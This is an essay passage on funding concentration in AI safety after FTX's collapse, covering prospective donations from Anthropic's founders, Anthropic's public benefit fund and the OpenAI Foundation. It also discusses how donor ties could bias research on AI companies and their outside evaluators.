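Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that had lost FTX money. It could help some of them, but it couldn't simply replace FTX. It also paused most new funding commitments for work on the long-term future for some weeks while it decided how much to raise its standards.

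Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of collapsing in the next five years. A lab can rely on one funder or get half of its money from each of two. The last row assumes a 50% chance that the two funders' fortunes depend on the same thing, so they survive or collapse together.

| The lab's funders | Chance of losing at least half its money | Chance of losing all of it |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
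| Two, independent | 19% | 1% |
| Two, possibly linked | 14.5% | 5.5% |

A lab with two funders is more likely to lose a large part of its budget than a lab with one, but less likely to lose all of it. A lab that can survive on half its budget is therefore better off with two.

Many groups that relied on the FTX Future Fund weren't in this position. Some had started because of its money and had no other large supporter. As a second large funder, the fund had made the field less concentrated, but those groups depended on it as heavily as others depended on Open Philanthropy. They also had little time to find other funders, because the fund lasted less than nine months.

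The prospect of a second funder also made the problem seem less urgent. Moskovitz later wrote that when FTX appeared, it felt as if the field would have several large funders, and that he became fixated on the issue again once FTX was gone. The Associated Press quotes the head of Wild Animal Initiative as saying that effective altruists, who try to direct donations to where they do the most good, have learned not to depend too heavily on any one funder.

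### Money from the AI companies

The next large funders will probably get their money from AI. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at that valuation. If they spent a tenth of that money on AI safety over ten years, they would give about $1.1 billion a year, slightly more than Coefficient expects to give in 2026.

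Anthropic itself plans a separate fund. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval, and lets the board add 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. At the IPO price, 5% is worth about $75 billion. According to Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion.

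Much of this money will go to other causes. Anthropic says that its safety research will stay inside the company and that the fund might address, for example, the effects of AI on workers. It also rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so the fund can't replace Good Ventures in advocacy, where groups have trouble getting money. Only one of the OpenAI Foundation's three initial programs, AI resilience, is close to AI safety. In October the foundation announced $50 million for 163 community nonprofits, including arts groups and local news outlets (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

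The founders' judgment may also be less independent of Coefficient's than their separate fortunes suggest. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism. Two of the founders, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, were among the four technical advisors who reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy in 2016. Olson notes that Amodei had written about his own donations on GiveWell's blog as early as 2010. Seven founders with separate foundations could still disagree with each other and with Coefficient, particularly if they hired people from elsewhere.

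Anthropic's 5,300 employees might add more variety than the founders because there are so many of them. But most are busy and have never made a large grant. If they all ask Coefficient for advice, Coefficient will direct a larger share of the field's money than before. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, said in July that it might grow a lot but that he did "not expect us to play an overwhelmingly dominant role".

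### Who pays for research on the companies

Safety researchers often study the companies that made these donors rich. They might find that an Anthropic model is dangerous, or argue that governments should stop companies from building more powerful models. Either could reduce the value of Anthropic's shares, and therefore how much its founders can give away.

Anthropic's founders presumably believe in their company's approach to safety. If they mostly fund outside researchers who share that belief, they could bias the field as the drug companies did with heart drugs, even if they threaten no one and every grant is sincere.

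The conflict is not equally serious for all of these donors:

- Anthropic's public benefit fund is the least independent, because the company will own it outright.
- The OpenAI Foundation has the power to appoint OpenAI's board, so it is supposed to control the company, not the other way around. But a grantee that criticizes OpenAI is still criticizing the foundation's main asset and, indirectly, its oversight.
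- Employees can sell their shares before giving. Once they have sold, bad news about Anthropic no longer shrinks their gifts, although those who still work there may not want to pay for criticism of their employer.

Coefficient's main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, have a similar link because they invested early in Anthropic. A spokesperson said that they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. But if the nonprofit still holds the shares, how much it can give away depends on Anthropic's success.

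Groups that inspect AI companies have the most to lose from a funder with such ties. In November OpenAI let four outside organizations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, begin assessing its safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cool-off periods. If one of these organizations got most of its income from the OpenAI Foundation, readers would have good reason to doubt a favorable report, even if the work were careful.

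The new donors could reduce the problem by selling their shares early, making long grants they can't cancel, and letting evaluators with no stake in AI companies choose the grantees. Outsiders could then check whether any of the money reaches the companies' critics. If a founder of Anthropic paid for several years of work by people trying to prove Anthropic wrong, the field would get something that Coefficient can't fully provide, because it also has ties to the company.
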